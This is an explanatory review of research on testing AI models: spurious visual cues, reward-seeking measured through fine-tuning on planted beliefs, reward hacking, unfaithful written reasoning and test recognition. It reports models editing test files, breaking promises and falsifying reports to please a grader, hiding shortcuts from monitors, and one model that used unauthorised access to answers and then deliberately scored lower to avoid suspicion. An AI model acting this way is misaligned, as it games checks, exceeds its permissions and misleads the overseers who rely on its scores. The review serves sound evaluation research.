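| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
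| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 15.3% | 31.5% | 72.6% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original images. The researchers chose images that GPT-4o had got wrong, so its score on them means little. The low scores of models not used in the selection, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are better evidence that different models share shortcuts. The comparison with ordinary questions still exaggerates the effect of the cues, because questions that one strong model gets wrong tend to be hard for other reasons too.

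Asking the models to reason step by step helped little. Warning them about misleading features helped more, raising GPT-4o's score on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%. The largest gains came from fine-tuning on generated images with the cues. The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on patterns that they had left out of training:

| Model and training | Original images, new patterns | Ordinary questions |
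|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, before | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, trained on cue images | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, trained on a mixture | 64.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, before | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, trained on cue images | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, trained on a mixture | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general habit of looking at the whole scene, and that they did worse on ordinary questions because they had been relying on shortcuts to answer them. The models could also have produced these results by learning to avoid the obvious answer, since the most prominent cue suggests a wrong answer in every cue image. That rule would work on new patterns of the same kind but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. After training on the mixture, which discourages this rule, both models kept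 most of their gains but still did worse on ordinary questions than before.

### Searching for cues that nobody suspects

SpuriVerse partly removes the need for somebody to suspect a cue before testing for it. Other methods automate more of the search. Many look for an *error slice*, a group of similar inputs on which a model does unusually badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines it by the condition

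average loss in the slice > average loss overall + ε,

where ε is a margin that the user chooses, and the inputs in the slice should be alike enough for a person to interpret. *CB-SLICE* (2026) groups errors using concepts that people can read, and reports finding both known failures and new ones. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only a classifier's output probabilities. After its developers used the cues it found to correct a classifier for Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, competitive with methods that have access to the model's internals or data.

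It is hard to measure how often these methods succeed because, as *HiBug2* (2025) points out, there is no agreed list of a model's true error slices to compare the results with. Success on Waterbirds shows that a method can recover a cue its developers already knew about. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds that a search for slices can miss failures that are rare in the evaluation data. This limit is severe when accuracy stays flat, because a shortcut that works on every test example causes no errors there, so a method that groups errors cannot detect it.

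Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, avoid the need for errors. Their method examines models that rank images by how well they match a text query. Software writes a caption for every image and lists the things that the captions mention. For each thing e, it then calculates

Δ(e) = (share of the top-ranked images with e) − (share of all images with e).

When the researchers ranked a collection of faces by the word "good", one model put too many smiling faces at the top. The features the method found separated strongly matching images from the rest with an average AUC of 0.93 across four datasets. Of 15 associations found in one collection of faces, 14 pointed in the same direction in another, where chance would give seven or eight, although some were much weaker.

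Captioning software makes mistakes, but Parent and colleagues prove that these need not reverse the result. If it mentions a smile in a share α of smiling faces and a share β of the others, then on average

observed Δ = (α − β) × true Δ.

With α = 0.7 and β = 0.2, for example, a true excess of 20 points appears as 10. The proof assumes that α and β are the same for top-ranked images as for the rest. If the captioning software has the same associations as the ranking model, it may mention smiles more readily in the top-ranked images, and the method could then show a difference that does not exist. A positive result also shows only that smiling faces rank higher. To find out whether the smile is the reason, a tester would have to change only the smile.

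Comparing two equally accurate models can also help a tester find conflict cases. The tester could run both on unlabelled data and read the inputs on which they disagree, since the models may be relying on different cues there. Two copies of BERT in the retraining study gave different answers to about 7% of the ordinary test examples, which would leave roughly 680 to read. Many of those would be borderline cases rather than signs that the models use different cues, and if both models had learned the same shortcut, their disagreements would not reveal it.

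Internal measurements can also narrow a search for failures. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes a search through rewordings of 241 questions that a language model had answered correctly. A score based on the model's internals, fixed before anyone saw the new answers, helped pick out rewordings that made the model fail. But the search found no new type of wording that reliably caused failures.

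### What a passed test proves

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model departs from the intended rule, but a model that passes may still depart from it on other inputs. Yang and colleagues likewise warn against treating a good score on SpuriVerse as proof that a model uses no shortcuts. A pass supports the narrower claim that the model's answers don't depend on the tested cues within the tested range.

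The number of cases limits even this claim. If a tester pastes a tag onto 100 randomly chosen pictures and no answer changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. A test that records only final answers can also miss a weak influence. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that, in experiments on six models, naming an object that has a typical colour made the models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour actually in the picture. They still reported the actual colour for 64–79% of clear pictures.

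The test result also depends on the strength of the cue. Suppose a model gives a weight of 1 to an object's shape and 0.6 to a small tag. The shape outweighs the tag whenever they conflict, so the model passes. If the tag's influence grows with its size, a tag twice as large has a weight of 1.2 and changes the answer. Two different small tags, each with a weight of 0.6, would also change the answer if they appeared together, although the model would pass a test of either one alone.

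## Tests of motive in language models: changed beliefs and written reasoning

Conflict cases work well for testing cues because a tester can see and edit the cue. An aim is harder to test for because it isn't part of the input and a language model may recognise that it is being tested.

Even a simple program's aim is easy to misjudge. Langosco and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned as much reward as going for the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the end of the level. The obvious remedy is to train the agent on levels with the coin in other places, where running right would not earn the reward.

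That remedy may not work for language models. Developers train many of them by *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may score the model in training or in a later test, or monitor it in use. The table compares such a model with one that aims to do the task as its developers intend.

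| Situation | Model that aims at the task | Reward-seeking model |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards correct code | Writes correct code | Writes correct code |
| The grader would catch tampering with the tests | Writes correct code | Writes correct code |
| The grader would miss the tampering | Writes correct code | May tamper |
| Nothing is grading the code | Writes correct code | Hard to predict |

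Scores can't distinguish the two models in the first two situations. More varied training doesn't necessarily help, because each new training task comes with its own grader. If that grader rewards the right thing, and the model can work out what the grader rewards, both aims lead to the same action on the new task too.

Counting cases of cheating doesn't measure reward-seeking either. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from *reward hacking*, earning a high reward through actions that the designers did not intend. A well-known boat-racing program hacked its reward by going in circles, but it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a language model might consider writing the expected test results into its code, but solve the problem properly because it concludes that a grader would probably notice. It would then be doing what the developers wanted for a reason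 they did not want.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues test for reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about its grader and measuring how its actions change. A "belief" here is a claim that the model treats as true when it answers or acts. In one version of the test, the claims concern two ways of building a list in the programming language Python: a compact expression called a comprehension, or a longer for-loop. Either is acceptable, so neither choice makes the code wrong. The test has five steps:

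1. Describe a fictional world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer for-loops.
2. Have a language model expand the description into thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
3. Produce a second set of documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

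Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half describing what the grader likes and half describing what the users like. None of the documents shows an AI model acting on these preferences, because the copy could then simply imitate the example.

If R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions, then

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

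A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues usually report the gap in log-odds, replacing each R with ln(R/(1 − R)), because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The test must give the two parties opposing preferences, because a model may otherwise infer one party's preference from the other's. In early experiments, the researchers changed beliefs about only one party at a time and could not tell from the results whom a model was trying to please. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that aims to please users might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

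Stating the grader's preference in the prompt could save a tester a great deal of work, but the model might not believe it, or might take it as a sign of a test and act on what it thinks the evaluator wants to see. Højmark and colleagues give examples of their own experimental models and GPT-5.5 treating such a prompt as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it was seeking reward while appearing not to.

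### Validation on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues planted known aims in a model, much as other researchers plant shortcuts to check an attribution map against a known answer. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model whom to please, kept the attempts in which it did so, rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be the model's own goal, and fine-tuned the model on the edited attempts.

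The test identified the right party for all three models on short Python tasks. For the grader-pleasing model, the gap between the grader and users was 81 percentage points. On three other sets of coding tasks, the test was right again for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader.

Højmark and colleagues blame that model's training rather than the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and separate checks showed that the user-pleasing model had learned its aim less firmly than the others. Training it to please users did move the gap towards users. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that a small gap in favour of the grader doesn't establish a model's main aim. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence than the gap's sign in a single version.

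The validation is also limited because it relied on a small amount of fine-tuning, which probably gives a model a fairly shallow habit of pleasing somebody. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that an aim formed over a long RL run might respond differently to the test.

### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

The main experiment followed one model across four checkpoints, which OpenAI supplied from an RL run of o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law as a control that should matter little to a coding model. They fine-tuned 36 copies of every checkpoint to cover the six pairs of parties, three features of coding style, and two directions for each.

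They then ran the copies on 14 coding evaluations. Ten involved ethical choices, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code. Averaged over all 14, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints were not simply more responsive to everything they had read. The increase was clearest on the short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, and less certain on two other evaluations.

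Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the test for honesty. One set of documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set swapped the two. In the evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column converts the rates to log-odds.

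| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. In a second task, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a report. The gap was again small early in training and large later.

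This change in the model's aim, or at least in one influence on its actions, was measured in a single training run. The run was meant to make the model more capable, so it is not a clean case of a score staying flat while the reasons change. But an ordinary honesty test could easily have missed the change. If late o3 had believed the grader was checking for honesty, it would have broken its promise only 9% of the time, less often than early o3 did under either belief.

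### Does the fine-tuning disturb what it measures?

The documents changed more than beliefs about the grader. The early checkpoint broke its promise considerably less often after fine-tuning on them, even when they stated that the grader rewards finishing the task. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty and promises made the model more honest in general. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as before under one belief, but its rate dropped to 9% under the other.

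The rates of 40% and 87% therefore don't show how often the original checkpoints would break a promise. The comparison between copies is more reliable, because if both sets of documents shift the model towards honesty by the same amount on the log-odds scale, the shift cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. It doesn't cancel out if one set has a stronger effect, for example because its account of the grader is easier to believe.

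Højmark and colleagues matched the documents for length, number and tone to prevent this. They also argue that a remaining flaw in the documents could not explain a change between checkpoints, since every checkpoint read the same text. But it could if the documents about the grader were more persuasive than the others and later checkpoints were better at absorbing what they read. The gap would then grow without any change of aim. The researchers examined this and several other explanations and found that none explained the results well. The gaps between the other parties also stayed steady, which counts against a general improvement in absorbing documents but doesn't rule out a flaw specific to the documents about the grader.

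Fine-tuning and ablation both produce a new model, so researchers who use either method must draw conclusions about the original model from a changed one. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the original and fine-tuned models across a wide range of unrelated prompts, which would have shown whether the documents had changed anything else.

A failure to find reward-seeking is also hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before the test worked reliably, and even then the fine-tuned models did not always recall the implanted claims during a task. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have suited the model.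 The evidence that reward-seeking increases over time comes from one run of one OpenAI model, so the Olmo result is a good reason not to assume that every RL run has this effect.

### The effect of reward-hacking training

In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that had been trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had used programming tasks with a grader that only ran unit tests (short programs that check whether code works), and both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model sided with the grader on whether to use comprehensions or for-loops in short Python tasks, averaging over the three opposing parties.

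| Model | Gap before reward-hacking training | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents did not mention test files, and a preference for comprehensions is unrelated to editing them, so a model that had learned only to edit tests would have had no reason to change its coding style. The results therefore suggest that the training produced a broader tendency to satisfy the grader, especially in gpt-oss-120b. Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that this model became reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5.

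The effect was smaller in Kimi K2.5, perhaps partly because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, while a different company makes Kimi. Kimi's results on the promise-keeping task were too uncertain to show a clear increase.

Højmark and colleagues propose measuring the gap repeatedly during training, as an early warning that the grader is rewarding something its developers don't want. They have not yet tested whether the gap rises before the hacking becomes obvious, as an early warning would require. The same question applies to the persona features found in models with emergent misalignment.

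### Why such traits spread

The grader in an RL run scores what a model does without access to the model's reasons. A habit of reasoning about the grader can still become more common if it tends to occur in answers that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how selection changes the average value of a trait.

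In the simplest version, each answer either has the trait or lacks it, and training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward. If a share p of answers has the trait, then

change in p = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) / r̄,

where r₁ is the average reward of answers with the trait, r₀ the average reward of those without it, and r̄ the overall average. Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and these earn 0.9 on average while the rest earn 0.8. The overall average is 0.82, and one round of selection raises the share from 20% to about 22%. Small advantages of this kind add up over many rounds.

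If the grader always rewards the right thing and both kinds of answer do equally well, then r₁ = r₀ in the formula, and selection neither spreads reward-seeking nor removes it. If the grader has flaws that a reward-seeking model can exploit, r₁ is higher than r₀ and the trait spreads. If p is zero, selection has no effect because the trait never occurs.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* illustrates the effect in a small simulated system trained with GRPO, a common RL method. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

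A correlation with reward doesn't explain why training would favor reward-seeking over other traits that also earn high rewards. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical essay, suggests that the variety of training tasks matters. When a model trains on many kinds of task, it practices a trick that works for only one kind on that kind alone. Reasoning about what the grader will reward could be useful in all of them, so if practice on one task carries over to the rest, this general strategy improves faster as the number of tasks grows.

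In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training was varied enough. The rarer it was at the start, the more kinds of task the training had to include. This result depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as the narrower skills do. The essay also assumes, unrealistically, that getting better at a task in the ordinary way never makes a reward-seeking model better at it. Readers also objected that habits suited to a particular task might be easier to learn than reasoning about rewards, and that many skills, such as arithmetic, carry over between tasks without being reward-seeking.

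*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, provides a way to test such arguments with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, splits the change in a trait's frequency into the contributions of separate training pressures. The researchers checked it on several RL set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Varied training normally corrects shortcuts, as it would for the agent that ran right, but according to this theory it can favour a general shortcut like reward-seeking even as it removes narrow ones.

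The theory describes pressures that may not have their expected effect, so a developer who wanted to know whether reward-seeking had spread in a particular model would still have to measure it.

### Whether written reasoning reveals the basis

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it seems like an easier way to learn their motives. This reasoning is *faithful* if it mentions what the answer actually depended on.

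To test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a note attributing that answer to a professor. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

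In an earlier experiment, described in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose A when it was wrong, and gave plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern.

These models are old, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones. The questions were also simple enough that a model could follow a hint without writing anything about it, whereas a model carrying out a plan with many steps may have to write some of them down. But the experiments show that a model can give a sensible-looking argument for an answer that had a different cause, so if the model doesn't mention a cue, that is weak evidence that it didn't use it.

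Models also sometimes take actions aimed at a grader without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues report that, in tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of their attempts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so at least 7% of attempts included such an action with no written reasoning about the grader. When the reasoning did mention the grader, it was still informative. In one attempt, late o3 recalled that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, reasoned that the grader would mark the task as failed unless the tests passed, and decided to make a promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, and they add that the reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to the action that follows.

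Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The written reasoning alone would have shown a large improvement, much of which came from the model no longer mentioning what it did.

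The selection formula may explain why. Suppose a proper solution earns 0.6 on average, a shortcut earns 1, and the penalty subtracts 0.3 from any answer whose reasoning mentions a shortcut. An openly discussed shortcut then earns 0.7, while an unmentioned one still earns 1. Training now favours unmentioned shortcuts over openly discussed ones, but both still earn more than the proper solution. A penalty large enough to push openly discussed shortcuts below 0.6 would make them rarer still, but unmentioned ones would still earn 1.

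Google cites the incident to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy preserves a source of evidence about a model's reasons, but the evidence is still incomplete. The models in the hint experiments didn't mention their hints, even though nobody had deliberately trained them to hide anything.

### When a model recognises a test

If a model can tell that it is being tested and acts differently as a result, its score on a behavioural test does not describe how it acts in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of behavioural tests of alignment.

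Simple arithmetic shows how much recognition can distort a score. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of situations that it takes to be real and never misbehaves when it recognises a test, which happens in a share q of test cases. The test then records

measured misbehaviour = (1 − q) × b.

| Version | Misbehaviour in real use (b) | Tests recognised (q) | Measured misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
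| Old | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| New, same behaviour | 20% | 90% | 2% |
| New, worse behaviour | 40% | 87.5% | 5% |

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its measured misbehaviour rate is the share of tests it fails to recognise multiplied by how often it misbehaves in those tests. A model that only gets better at recognising tests therefore appears to have improved, and one that misbehaves twice as often in real use can keep the same score if it also fails to recognise half as many tests. Adding more test cases doesn't help, because it only measures the same product more precisely.

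Recognising a test matters most for a reward-seeking model, since a test is a situation with a grader in it. Højmark and colleagues report that some of the same researchers had earlier found that training against deceptive behaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders during training. Such a model may learn what the graders reward and act differently when it sees no grader.

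*System cards*, the reports developers publish with new models, show that some models respond to being graded. Højmark and colleagues summarise several from 2026. In one incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might have looked suspicious, so its score reflected a decision about what score to get.

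Other findings come from models' internal activations. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of these activations found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish training tasks that were easier to cheat on from harder ones. This distinction grew during training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

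The intervention on Fable 5 is the strongest of these results because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. A monitor's signal alone might reflect information that the model contains but doesn't use, as with the camera details in image encoders. But the lower reward doesn't show which aim the representation served, because a model that aims only to meet a task's requirements also needs some idea of how they are checked.

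Developers have also begun to consider whether a model recognizes that it is being tested when they assess its dangerous capabilities. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of whether the model could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. A model that hides an ability in such an assessment would score too low and look safer than it is.

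Changing a model's beliefs by fine-tuning avoids part of the problem, because the test prompt doesn't need to mention a grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues searched all their models' attempts for signs that a model doubted its implanted beliefs and found no clear case. They are unsure whether this will last. A more capable model might recognise that someone has altered its beliefs and suppress the behaviour the alteration was meant to reveal.
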